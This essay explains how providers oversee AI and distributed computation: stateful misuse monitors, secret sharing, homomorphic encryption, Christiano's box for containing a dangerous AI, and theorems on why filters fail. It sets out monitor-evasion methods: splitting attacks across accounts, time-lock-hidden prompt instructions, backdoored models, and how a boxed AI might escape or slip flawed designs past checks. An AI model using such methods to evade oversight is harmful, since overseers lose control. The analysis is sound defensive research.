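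To test the monitor, the researchers built AI agents that split security exercises across separate accounts, and hid the agents' conversations among many more harmless ones. At a modest false alarm rate, a standard monitor caught only 20% of these attacks, though it caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation.

The stateful monitor did better than standard monitors, but not by a huge margin. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best standard monitor caught 55% at the same rate of wrong refusals. At a more aggressive setting, the stateful monitor caught 85% of attacks and wrongly refused 4.3% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor would have had to wrongly refuse 9% to catch as many attacks.

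It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. On a measure of slow detections, attackers completed about 25 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37 under a standard monitor. Earlier detection matters because an overseer can't get stolen data back, but 25 steps may still be enough to do serious damage.

Timing an alarm is difficult even within one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on simulated conversations. A monitor got credit only if its first alarm came after the AI had committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the attacker's goal. The best monitors distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones very well, scoring 0.95 for divided tasks, but all of them timed their alarms poorly. Timing matters because an early alarm interrupts work that may be innocent,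 while a late one is useful only to investigators.

Brown and colleagues also had six people attack their monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. The attackers found ways to delay detection, which led to improvements. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse variants of the same jailbreak across accounts. The researchers say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

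### Why more harmless traffic makes detection harder

Suppose a provider handles a million harmless conversations and 20 harmful campaigns a day, and the monitors perform as they did in the test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The stateful monitor would catch about 13 campaigns and wrongly refuse 14,700 harmless conversations. A standard monitor would catch 11 campaigns with the same number of wrong refusals. Even the stateful monitor would refuse more than 1,100 harmless conversations for each campaign it caught.

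The provider could have people review the alarms before refusing anyone. At five minutes each, the false alarms alone would keep about 150 reviewers busy for eight hours a day. The campaigns would continue while their alarms awaited review.

If harmless traffic then grew to ten million conversations a day, with the same 20 campaigns, the same settings would produce 147,000 wrong refusals a day. To get back to 14,700, the provider would have to cut the rate of wrong refusals from 1.47% to 0.147%. It would need to require stronger evidence before refusing, so the monitor would miss some campaigns it used to catch. Both versions of the example are probably too optimistic, because harmful conversations are much rarer in them than in the test.

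Another difficulty with clustering is that as traffic grows, more harmless requests happen to resemble parts of an attack. These requests probably end up in the same clusters as the real evidence, making it harder for the language model to notice that evidence.

Brown and colleagues report that their stateful monitor keeps its advantage over the standard monitor as harmless traffic grows very large, but that the advantage narrows. Their main figures show the fall in detection more clearly than the narrowing. With only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, depending on its settings, and the standard monitor caught 75%, a gap of 6 to 12 points. With more harmless traffic, the gap was about 11 points, though the rates of wrong refusals differed slightly.

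### Linking requests, and the cost to privacy

The ten weak signals in the earlier arithmetic became strong evidence only because they came from one user. If ten strangers had sent those requests, multiplying the odds would have been a mistake. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that the defence depends on whether the overseer can link requests to the party that combines the answers.

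Accounts don't reliably identify who is making the requests. One campaign to copy Claude's abilities, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another. In another case, a single account belonged to a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Tracking requests by account would have divided the campaign's activity among thousands of histories and combined the activity of the reseller's customers in one.

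Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. When it detects signs of abuse, it can also require users to verify their identity. These measures make it easier to link requests, but they reduce privacy for legitimate users as well as attackers. To find related requests, a provider has to examine everyone's conversations and keep at least the suspicious ones. Anthropic observes that AI providers are gaining a view of threats that even governments lack. In gaining it, providers also see a great deal of legitimate research and private business.

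Monitoring across accounts can also penalise people for what others do. If 200 students asked for help with the same security exercise, their similar and somewhat suspicious requests would resemble an attack divided among many accounts. A student might then get a refusal because of classmates' questions and have no way of knowing why.

A provider can limit the loss of privacy by keeping only the most suspicious conversations and deleting them after a fixed time, but early deletion makes slow campaigns harder to detect. Linking requests across providers would reduce privacy further, because companies would have to share information about their users. Even then, the companies would miss requests to a weaker model that someone runs on a private computer, as in the pairs of models that Jones and colleagues tested.

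These drawbacks are easiest to justify when the possible harm is catastrophic and the list of forbidden results is short. A short list produces fewer false alarms and gives the provider less reason to store ordinary conversations. Catching two more campaigns out of 20 could justify a lot of monitoring if each might start a pandemic, but much less if each aimed to break into a few email accounts.

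For dual-use biology, Anthropic argues that filters can't reliably tell what a user intends, and that the most capable help should go only to users whose legitimacy the provider has verified. It also wants providers to retain some data to identify misuse. Restricting access this way would place most of the loss of privacy on people who seek the most dangerous kinds of help. It would also shut out some legitimate researchers, such as those without an institution to vouch for them.

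## Computing on data that the workers cannot read

Stateful monitoring works only if the overseer can read the requests, and many honest requesters would rather keep theirs private. A hospital might want help analysing records that it isn't allowed to show to outsiders. The owner of the family papers might not want a thousand strangers to learn the archive's password.

Cryptographers have two main ways to let workers compute on data that the workers can't read. In secure multi-party computation, several workers each hold a piece of the data that means nothing alone. In fully homomorphic encryption, one worker holds all the data encrypted and computes on it without decrypting it. Both methods protect honest requesters but also make it harder for a worker to notice a harmful job.

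### Sharing a secret number

The coin toss in the previous section split a secret between two people, both of whom were needed to recover it. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a more flexible way to split a secret. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't.

Suppose the secret is 4. The requester draws a line with height 4 at position 0 and a randomly chosen slope, say 2. Three workers each get one share, which is the height of the line at position 1, 2 or 3, so their shares are 6, 8 and 10. Workers 1 and 2 can compare shares, see that the line rises by 2 at each step, and follow it back from 6 to 4. Any other pair can do the same.

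With ordinary numbers, a single share could hint at the secret, because the possible slopes can't all be equally likely. Practical schemes therefore use a limited set of numbers that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Here the numbers run from 0 to 10, and anyone who gets a result outside that range adds or subtracts 11 until it fits.

The requester picks the slope from these eleven numbers with equal probability. Worker 1 then knows only that the secret plus the slope gives 6. The secret could be 4 with a slope of 2, 5 with a slope of 1, or 9 with a slope of 8, because 17 wraps around to 6. Every possible secret fits exactly one slope, so all eleven remain as likely as before, and no amount of computing power would help the worker narrow them down.

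A requester who fears that workers will pool their shares can use a curve instead of a line. If the highest power in the curve's formula is x^t, t workers together learn nothing about the secret, but t + 1 can recover it.

### Calculating with shares

Workers can also calculate with numbers that they hold only as shares. Suppose the requester shares a second secret, 2, on a line with slope 5. The table shows what each worker holds at each stage.

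| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Shares of 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Sums of the two shares | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Products of the two shares | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Repaired shares of the product | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Addition is easy and requires no messages between the workers. Each worker adds its two shares, and the results lie on a new line. This line rises by 7 from worker 1 to worker 2, so its height at position 0 is 2 − 7, which wraps around to 6, the sum of the two secrets.

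Multiplication is harder. If workers 1 and 2 multiply their own shares and draw a line through the results, 9 and 8, they get 10 at position 0 instead of 8. The reason is that two straight lines multiplied together make a parabola. The formula (4 + 2x)(2 + 5x) contains a term in x², so its degree, or highest power, has gone from one to two. Three points determine a parabola, and its height at position 0 is

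3 × (first height) − 3 × (second height) + (third height)

which here gives 27 − 24 + 5 = 8, the right answer.

All three workers now have to cooperate to recover a number that any two could have recovered before. Multiplying by another secret would raise the degree to three, and three workers could not recover the result at all. They therefore have to bring the product back onto a line before they go on:

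1. Each worker treats its own product as a new secret and shares it among all three workers, on a new line with a random slope.
2. Each worker now holds one share of each product, and combines them with the formula above.

If the three new slopes are 1, 4 and 6, the workers get 5, 2 and 10, which lie on a line that falls by 3 at each step, so any two workers can again use it to recover 8. The repair works because the formula only adds shares and multiplies them by fixed numbers, which workers can do without learning the secrets. But it requires a round of messages for every multiplication, or for every batch of multiplications that don't depend on one another.

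The same reasoning shows how many workers the requester needs. To keep a secret from any t workers who pool their shares, the requester uses a curve of degree t. Multiplication doubles the degree to 2t, and recovering a curve of that degree takes 2t + 1 points. So the requester needs at least 2t + 1 workers, of whom only t, a minority, may collude, which is called the honest-majority condition. Two workers can't meet it, because even when t = 1 the product lies on a parabola, which takes three points to recover.

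Addition and multiplication are enough to run any program of limited length, because computer chips can build every operation from AND and XOR. For two bits a and b, AND is the product ab, and XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, is a + b − 2ab.

### What the 1980s established

Secure multi-party computation aims to replace a trusted outsider. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (Beaver, 1990) gives the example of company trustees who want to hold a secret vote by telephone but have nobody they trust to count it. They should learn only what a trusted counter would have announced. That result can still reveal individual votes, since a unanimous vote shows how everyone voted.

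Researchers worked out much of what is possible within a few years. In 1986 Andrew Yao showed how two people can compute a joint result from inputs they keep private, and in 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson did the same for larger groups in which most members are reliable. Both methods assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Wigderson, and a second team of David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård, found methods that don't need this assumption. Like the example above, these methods protect the secret even from workers with unlimited computing power.

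Workers who send false numbers are harder to guard against than workers who only pool what they see. The 1988 methods work if less than a third of the group lies, so tolerating one liar takes a group of at least four. Beaver lists two later results that raise the limit to just under half, again without assuming that any problem is computationally hard.

Two parties can also multiply if they have some help in advance. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, use a technique that Beaver invented to run language models jointly between a client and a server. Beforehand, the two parties obtain shares of three numbers, a, b and c, where a and b are random and c is their product. To multiply two secrets x and y, they reveal x − a and y − b, which look random because a and b are. They then use

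xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

Each party can compute its share of the right-hand side on its own, because every term contains at most one secret number. But the random numbers must come from either a helper both parties trust or a cryptographic method that again depends on some problem being hard.

### Fully homomorphic encryption

A requester with only one worker, or with several who might all collude, needs a different method, such as fully homomorphic encryption. Craig Gentry built the first such scheme in 2009. Marten van Dijk and colleagues published a simpler one in 2010 that is small enough to try by hand.

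The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, the requester adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another is 1 + 4 + 505 = 510. To decrypt, the requester divides by 101 and takes the remainder. If it is odd, the bit is 1, and if it is even, the bit is 0. For 714 and 510 the remainders are 7 and 5, so both decrypt to 1.

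The worker sees only 714 and 510. Adding them gives 1,224, which leaves a remainder of 12 and so decrypts to 0, the XOR of the two bits. Multiplying them gives 364,140, which leaves 35 and so decrypts to 1, their AND. The worker computes both encrypted answers without learning the key, the bits or the results.

The weakness of this scheme is that the remainders grow. If the worker multiplies 364,140 by 510 again, the remainder should be 35 × 5 = 175, but this is more than 101, so it wraps around to 74. Because 74 is even, the requester gets 0 instead of 1. Real keys are far longer, but this only postpones the problem.

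Gentry's solution is called bootstrapping. The requester gives the worker an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the worker uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with a small remainder, so the worker can continue. Bootstrapping is slow. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system in which one bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on an Nvidia H100 chip, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Encrypted data in that system can go through only 13 multiplications in a row between bootstraps.

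Fully homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation depend on different assumptions. Homomorphic encryption needs no honest majority, but it assumes that nobody can efficiently solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. Schemes that publish an encrypted copy of the secret key also assume that doing so is safe. Multi-party computation with an honest majority needs neither assumption, but the requester has to trust that fewer than half of the workers will collude.

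### How much slower it is

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that homomorphic encryption slows AI models with more than 100 million parameters by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and that multi-party computation slows them by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The homomorphic systems are improving quickly.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen et al., September 2026) reported that a model with 8 billion parameters could process an encrypted text of 128 tokens in 366 seconds on one H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., November 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a similar task. An H100 should need roughly a hundredth of a second without encryption, so the slowdown is now about 10,000-fold.

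Adding chips brings diminishing returns. You and colleagues needed 25.3 seconds with eight H100s, which was less than four times as fast as with one. This is partly because some bootstraps have to wait for earlier ones to finish, another example of Amdahl's law.

Those figures cover reading a text. Writing a reply is harder because a language model chooses one token at a time, and each choice depends on the previous ones. In earlier systems, the client had to decrypt the model's output, choose the token and send it back encrypted, so the client had to stay online throughout. Kanpak and Unat built the first system that generates the whole reply on the server. It runs GPT-2 small, a tiny model by today's standards, and takes 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and another 544 seconds for each token, so a reply of 20 tokens would take more than four hours.

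For multi-party computation, *Federated Inference* (2026) reports a 50-fold to 200-fold slowdown on small networks, excluding communication time. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a three-party system called PUMA needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Cachemir* (2026), which uses homomorphic encryption, needs 1.61 minutes per token for a slightly larger model. PUMA is several years older and ran on different hardware, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that multi-party computation isn't always faster than homomorphic encryption in practice.

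Homomorphic encryption can slow ordinary programs more than AI models, which consist mostly of additions and multiplications on long lists of numbers. A program that works bit by bit on an ordinary processor runs at least a million times slower under this encryption. It also can't stop early, because stopping would reveal something about the data. In the key search, the machines would have to try every key even after one of them had found the right one.

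### What hiding does to oversight

In an ordinary key search, the worker who finds the key could open the archive before its owner does. Under either method, the worker would not know that the search had succeeded. A dishonest worker could not steal the data or use it for something else, but could still return a meaningless result. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows its instructions.

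Workers also lose much of their ability to refuse jobs. Someone who is willing to fold proteins but not to crack passwords can normally check which program is running. In the language-model systems above, the worker can still check, because the server can read the model and only the text is secret. Workers could therefore protect themselves by agreeing to run only certain known programs. But a requester can also encrypt the program itself and ask the worker to run a general-purpose interpreter on it. The worker then can't tell password cracking from protein folding, except perhaps by the job's size and running time.

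Even when the program is known, an AI provider can't read encrypted requests. Agyemang and colleagues aim to protect users from threats that include an insider or a subpoena exposing a provider's logs, but stateful monitoring depends on those logs. The provider would still see which account sent a request, when, and how often, which would have been enough to notice the inhuman pace of the 2025 espionage campaign. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests should also refuse them under encryption, since the provider runs the same model. Neither safeguard would do much to stop someone who patiently divides a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. The provider could run a filter under the same encryption, as the next section discusses.

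In multi-party computation, workers can inspect a job they suspect is harmful, which a single worker with encrypted data cannot do. In the example with three workers, any two can combine their shares and read the job. An honest requester fears this same collusion. A requester can prevent it by choosing workers who will never cooperate, but then nobody can inspect the job. If the workers include an overseer and an independent body such as a court, those two could inspect a job together, but neither could do so alone. This would protect privacy only as long as they rarely agreed to inspect jobs.

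For now, computing on hidden data is so slow that it discourages people from using it for large harmful jobs. A thousand machines could search 2^40 keys in 18 minutes, but a million-fold slowdown would turn this into about 35 years. A thief would do better to run the search openly, since workers can't tell whose data it targets anyway. The slowdown is less of a deterrent for short jobs. Someone who needs a dangerous answer from an AI model might be willing to wait a day for it if nobody could read the question.

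### Christiano's box

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposes using encryption to protect the outside world from a program, rather than to protect data from the workers. It considers an AI so capable that running it might be dangerous. Even a computer with no internet connection gives off heat and radio waves, and nobody can be sure what a superintelligent program could do with them.

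He proposes encrypting the AI and any information it needs, then running it for a limited time without decrypting anything. The AI's answer is also encrypted. The operators then destroy the AI and automatically check its answer while it is still encrypted. They decrypt a single bit, which shows whether the answer passed, and decrypt more only if it did.

The argument that running the AI is safe has four premises:

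1. Without the secret key, no feasible computation can tell an encryption of the dangerous AI from an encryption of a harmless program of the same length.
2. The machine that runs the AI handles only encrypted data and public keys.
3. The secret key stays out of reach of that machine.
4. If running the AI had a detectable effect on the outside world, an observer could run both encrypted programs, watch for the effect, and so tell which was which.

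If the encryption is secure, running the AI has no detectable effect on the outside world, because an observer who could detect one would have broken the encryption.

This argument covers even dangers that nobody has thought of. The operators don't have to list the ways a program might signal through radio waves or damage a chip, because any such effect would count as a way to break the encryption. One commenter suggested that the AI might send Morse code by pausing its computation. Christiano replied that an encrypted program can't pause, since the machine carries out the same operations whatever the program is computing.

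However, the argument covers only what happens outside the box before anyone decrypts the answer. Some commenters worried that the AI might create minds inside the box and make them suffer. Encryption would not prevent this, and nobody outside could tell if it was happening.

### Who holds the key, and what they read

*Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) likens boxing a superintelligence to handling a request from a malevolent user. The comparison works only if the user doesn't hold the key, because the box protects the world from the program inside it but not from whoever can decrypt the results. In ordinary outsourcing, the requester encrypts the data and keeps the key, so a malicious requester can read every result. To prevent misuse, an overseer would have to hold the key instead, and could then read the work of honest requesters too.

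Even a well-meaning keyholder might be curious about an answer that failed the check. Christiano hoped to destroy the original key and leave a restricted one that could decrypt only approved answers. This would require hiding a key inside a program that people can run but not take apart. In a later comment, he says that researchers have since made credible proposals for this, but he expects them to be even slower than homomorphic encryption.

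*FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) objects that whoever controls the key to a superintelligent system would have a dangerous amount of power. It suggests dividing the key among n people or institutions, so that at least m of them must agree before anyone can decrypt. Similarly, according to *Does FHE deserve this much attention?*, many designs that use homomorphic encryption for blockchains, the shared records behind cryptocurrencies, still rely on committees to manage keys and decrypt results. A committee reintroduces the problem of collusion, since any m of its members can read everything. Secrecy then depends on the members not colluding, as well as on the unproven mathematics that hides the data from the workers.

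Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, whose results contain small errors. Kanpak and Unat point out that a worker who sees decrypted results may be able to recover the secret key. Their client avoids this by never sending decrypted results back. An operator who published the answers from a box, or used them to write the next question, would need some other protection.

The answer itself is a greater danger. Each bit of it that people read lets the program choose between two outcomes. If a question has only one correct answer and a computer can check it, the program can choose only whether to answer. But if a thousand designs for a machine would pass the check, the program can choose among them, which gives it about ten bits of influence. It might choose a design with a flaw that the check doesn't cover.

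A unique answer that a computer can check, such as the key to a stranger's account, may still be harmful. A narrow check can stop a program from adding its own message, but it can't make a harmful request safe.

Christiano originally wanted to ask the boxed AI for the code of another AI and a proof that the new AI was friendly (safe for humanity). Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI safety, replied that people who could verify the work of a hostile superintelligence would very probably already know how to build a friendly AI themselves. Christiano disagreed, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but he accepted that the check was the weak point of the scheme. Such a proof would require a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody has.

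### Side channels and colluding machines

A side channel is a physical leak of information, for example through radio waves or the time a calculation takes. Leaks from the machine that runs the boxed AI don't matter because it holds nothing readable, but the machine that encrypts and decrypts must not leak at all, because it uses the secret key. Christiano recognised that a powerful AI with good sensor data might recover the key from such leaks. He suggested doing the calculations that use the key on a quantum computer, or splitting the key into pieces that the AI would have to find and combine. A more ordinary precaution is to keep the two machines far apart and use the key only after destroying the AI.

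The encryption must also use fresh random numbers that the AI can't predict. Otherwise, the AI might find inputs whose encrypted forms contain a message. Mistakes in the software could have the same effect, and some commenters thought a plain, well-tested barrier would be easier to get right. Christiano answered that most failures in practice come from the complicated systems around the encryption, and that here the surrounding system is simple. His answer is plausible for the box itself, but less so for an automatic check that has to judge a superintelligence's work.

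In 2026 a commenter on Christiano's post proposed using secure multi-party computation instead. The operators split the AI's code into shares and give them to three machines, which run it together using the methods for addition and multiplication described above. The operators then collect the shares of the answer. Each machine handles only numbers that look random, whatever the AI is doing. The AI can't make any one machine do something unusual, because an observer could then learn something about the AI from that machine alone, which the method makes impossible. This version doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard, so it would work even against an AI that could break every known form of encryption.

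But the guarantee covers only one machine at a time. Any two of the three hold enough shares to recover everything, so the scheme does not rule out effects that depend on two machines together, such as radio waves from both. Two dishonest operators could also compare shares. With homomorphic encryption, even combining the data from all the machines would reveal nothing without the key. The multi-party box therefore replaces a mathematical assumption with the assumptions that the machines are physically separated and the people running them are honest.

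Keeping the machines apart slows the computation. Researchers have demonstrated physical leaks over distances of up to 87.5 metres, so a cautious operator might place the machines at least a kilometre apart. Light takes 3.3 millionths of a second to travel that far. A program with a billion multiplications that must happen one after another would spend almost an hour waiting for messages, or almost four days if the machines were 100 kilometres apart. As with a time-lock puzzle, adding more machines would not shorten the wait.

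In a demonstration of the method, the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, ran only three times slower than usual. The test kept all three sets of shares on one computer, so it left out the delay and the physical separation on which the scheme depends.

### Whether anyone would pay for it

When Christiano made his proposal, he guessed that an encrypted program might run a couple of billion times slower even on special hardware, and thought that researchers might eventually reduce the slowdown to about a hundredfold. The 10,000-fold slowdown for language models is far smaller than his first figure, though it applies to a kind of program that suits encryption well. At that rate, a question that takes a minute to answer unencrypted would take about a week encrypted. Someone might accept that delay for a rare and very valuable question, such as how to prove an important theorem.

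Training takes far more computation. Covenant-72B, a model that volunteers trained over the internet, took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations. Encrypting that run at the same slowdown would take as much computing as 5 × 10^27 ordinary operations, about ten times what the largest models of late 2025 used. But training an AI involves running it, so a developer who encrypted only its later use would have already run it unencrypted at a time when it might be dangerous.

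*FHE Can't Save Us* estimates that even with several breakthroughs the slowdown would still be 10-fold to 100-fold, and that using multi-party computation to divide control would multiply it by another hundred. It argues that no AI company would voluntarily accept such a slowdown if its competitors did not.

Christiano has since written that he no longer endorses his proposal or finds it interesting. In a comment on *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption*, he says that even a tenfold slowdown would be hard to accept, and that more ordinary protections against side channels would be far less burdensome. He also doubts side channels will be an important part of the problem. He expects AI systems to cause a lot of trouble through wide deployment, or use inside the companies that build them, well before an AI confined to a box could transform the world.

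## Screening a computation before its result is released

Screening is a check that a job has to pass before it runs, or before anyone receives its result. A screener has to decide on each job as it arrives, whereas stateful monitoring allows a decision to be put off until suspicious requests add up. In return, a harmful job that fails the check does no damage. Christiano's box depended on such a check, since the operators would decrypt the AI's answer only if it passed.

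To screen a job, the overseer needs a definition of harm, the ability to read the job, and enough computing power to judge it. Harm is already hard to define in the key search, because it depends on who owns the archive, and the overseer can't tell that from the job. If the requester encrypts the job, the overseer can't read it either.

It may be impossible to tell what a program does without running it. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can predict, for every program, whether its results will have a given property. An overseer can get around this by running the job in isolation with a time limit and checking the output, but then the check takes as much computing power as the job.

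### Filters that are faster than the model

AI providers usually screen prompts with a filter much smaller than the model it protects, because a filter as large as the model would roughly double the cost of an answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no such filter can protect every possible model. Their main theorem starts from any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, there is also a model and a second source of prompts, about as fast as the first, such that:

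- prompts from the second source can make the model produce harmful output, and
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

Under the second condition, a filter that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless prompts would catch only about 1% of harmful ones, no better than refusing prompts at random.

The proof relies on the fact that a time-lock puzzle is much faster to make than to solve. An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in a puzzle that takes a set number of steps to solve, and put the puzzle in a prompt that otherwise looks ordinary. Suppose the model can carry out a billion steps in a row for each prompt, and the filter a million. If the puzzle takes 500 million steps, the model can read the instruction but the filter can't. Giving the filter more processors would not help, because the steps must be done one after another.

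The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved. A large quantum computer could break the original kind by factoring, though cryptographers have since built others from lattice problems, which may resist quantum computers. The harmless prompts must also be varied, because a service that accepted only a few hundred fixed requests could test each of them in advance. The theorem also assumes that the filter can't look inside the model when it is in use, though the filter's developers may try out prompts on the model during training.

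The biggest limitation is that Ball and colleagues constructed the model for the proof so that it finds the hidden instruction, opens the puzzle and obeys. They concede that this behaviour is contrived. An ordinary model would probably not look for the instruction, and might refuse even if it read it. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that works for all models, but it doesn't show how well filters work for any model people use.

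Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had seemed theoretical. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but we can't infer from it how likely such an attack on a language model is.

### Stronger filters and checks on answers

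The main theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, because such a filter could also solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues see little point in using one. If it is as capable as the model and safe, the provider could use it instead of the model, and if nobody knows whether it is safe, it needs a filter of its own.

The first half of this argument seems too quick, because a provider might trust a system to answer yes or no without trusting it to write software or send emails. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a similar arrangement, in which an AI that only explains and predicts would guard a more active one. They accept that the guard would have to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. The second half is harder to answer, because the guard's training can also go wrong.

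Even a stronger filter fails if the model cooperates with the attacker. Ball and colleagues prove this for a model that shares a secret key with the attacker, and for a model with a public key that the filter also knows. These results need weaker assumptions than time-lock puzzles do, and they hold for any filter that can't break the encryption. An AI company that screens its own model would face this problem only if someone had planted a backdoor in the model. But in general-purpose distributed computing, the requester often writes the program and supplies the data, so the program cooperates with the requester by design. An overseer can respond by accepting only programs that it already knows.

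A filter that checks the answer can block harm that a filter on the prompt might miss, because the result of following a hidden instruction may be plainly harmful. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can fail when harm is hard to recognise, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In this theorem, the harm depends on something hidden in the answer that no feasible check can find, and it appears only when someone acts on the answer. This definition of harm is as contrived as the model in the first theorem, but some real answers do have consequences that are hard to foresee. The paper's example is a complicated cost-cutting plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain kinds of clients.

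A filter could also rewrite every prompt, keeping its meaning, to try to destroy anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues connect this idea to watermarks, which are hidden patterns that show which model wrote a text. A harmful instruction can survive any kind of editing that a watermark can survive, so this defence would become less promising as watermarks improve.

They conclude that a model's judgment has to be part of the model, since no outside filter can supply it. The theorems don't fully establish this for ordinary models. But an overseer who relies on a small filter has only its success in tests as evidence that it works, and that evidence may not carry over to a new model.

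### How to compare two lists without revealing either

Screening is much easier when the overseer can list what is forbidden. Laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers, and a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. A manufacturer can compare each order with a list of known hazards before making anything. This check is exact, takes little computation, and examines the same sequence that the customer will receive.

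A DNA synthesis order may reveal a trade secret, and the list of hazards used to screen it could help the people the screening is meant to stop. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that finds matches between orders and the list while hiding each from the party that holds the other.

SecureDNA scrambles the pieces of DNA in an order and in the hazard list using a formula with a secret key, then compares the results. A public formula, called a hash, wouldn't keep the lists secret, because the pieces are so short that anyone could scramble all the likely ones and look for matches. Neither the company making the DNA nor the database holds the key, because the company could use it to search the hazard list and the database could use it to work out the orders. Instead, a separate group of key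 holders each have one share of the key, and they help to scramble pieces that they can't see.

Cryptographers call this method an oblivious pseudorandom function. "Pseudorandom" means that the results look random to anyone without the key, and "oblivious" means that the key holders learn neither the piece nor the result. An order goes through these steps:

1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a number.
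2. It blinds each number by combining it with a fresh random number, and sends the result to several key holders.
3. Each key holder applies its share of the key and sends back its answer.
4. The software combines the answers and removes the blinding, which leaves the scrambled piece.
5. The software sends the scrambled pieces to the database, which compares them with hazards that went through the same process earlier.
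6. If there is a match, the company refuses the order unless the customer has permission.

The previous section split the number 4 into shares of 6, 8 and 10, with numbers wrapping around at 11. The same shares can be used here, with 4 as the key. The scrambling rule is to raise a piece's number to the power of the key, divide by 23 and keep the remainder. If the piece's number is 2, the scrambled piece should be 2^4, or 16.

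The company chooses a random power, say 6, and computes 2^6 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. It sends 18 to the first two key holders. The first raises 18 to the power of its share, 6, and gets a remainder of 8 after dividing by 23. The second raises 18 to the power of its share, 8, and gets a remainder of 16.

The key equals twice the first share minus the second (12 − 8 = 4). Doubling an exponent squares the result, and subtracting exponents means dividing, so the company squares the first answer and divides by the second (64/16 = 4). This gives the blinded number raised to the power of the whole key, although nobody has put the key together.

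To remove the blinding, the company squares the 4 and gets 16, the right answer. Squaring works because the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps in this system. Raising one of these powers to the power of 6 and then squaring it is the same as raising it to the power of 12, which is the same as raising it to the power of 1.

The key holders saw only 18, which could have come from any piece with a suitable random power. In the real system the numbers are enormous, and the key holders do part of the combining themselves.

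Baum and colleagues illustrate the design with five key holders, any three of whom are enough. The key shares change regularly, so a thief would have to break into three key holders between one change and the next. The database gives the company a dated certificate that the order was screened, which could help the company show later that it was careful.

Whoever runs the database still learns how long an order is, which entries it matches, and possibly whether two customers ordered some of the same pieces. The company that makes the DNA has to read the order, so the system hides it only from the screeners. Customers who print DNA on a machine in their own laboratory can keep the sequence from everyone else.

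### What the test measured

Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 67 million base pairs, the units of DNA, from past orders for over 150,000 genes and shorter strands. The orders came from companies in the United States, Europe and China. About 61 million base pairs were for biological research and 6 million for storing data in DNA.

The system flagged about 0.9% of the sequences and would have refused roughly half of those. The researchers investigated each flagged sequence and found that all of them came from a listed hazard or a close relative, so none was a random false alarm. They estimate that the system would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide.

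These figures compare well with the stateful monitor for AI conversations, which wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless ones. But the AI monitor's task is much harder because it has to infer what someone intends, whereas SecureDNA only has to find exact matches with a list that experts prepared. The experts had also removed entries that occur in harmless DNA.

The test mainly measured how often the system would trouble ordinary customers. It gives little information about how many hazards the system would miss, since few, if any, of these customers were trying to evade it. A list of hazards also covers only what someone has thought to add. Baum and colleagues expect screening to become less effective as software for designing new proteins improves.

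The SecureDNA prototype could privately screen 10 billion base pairs a year on servers costing about $8,000, and it checked a typical order faster than most web pages load. It avoids the huge slowdown of encrypted language models because it hides only one simple operation, comparing two numbers.

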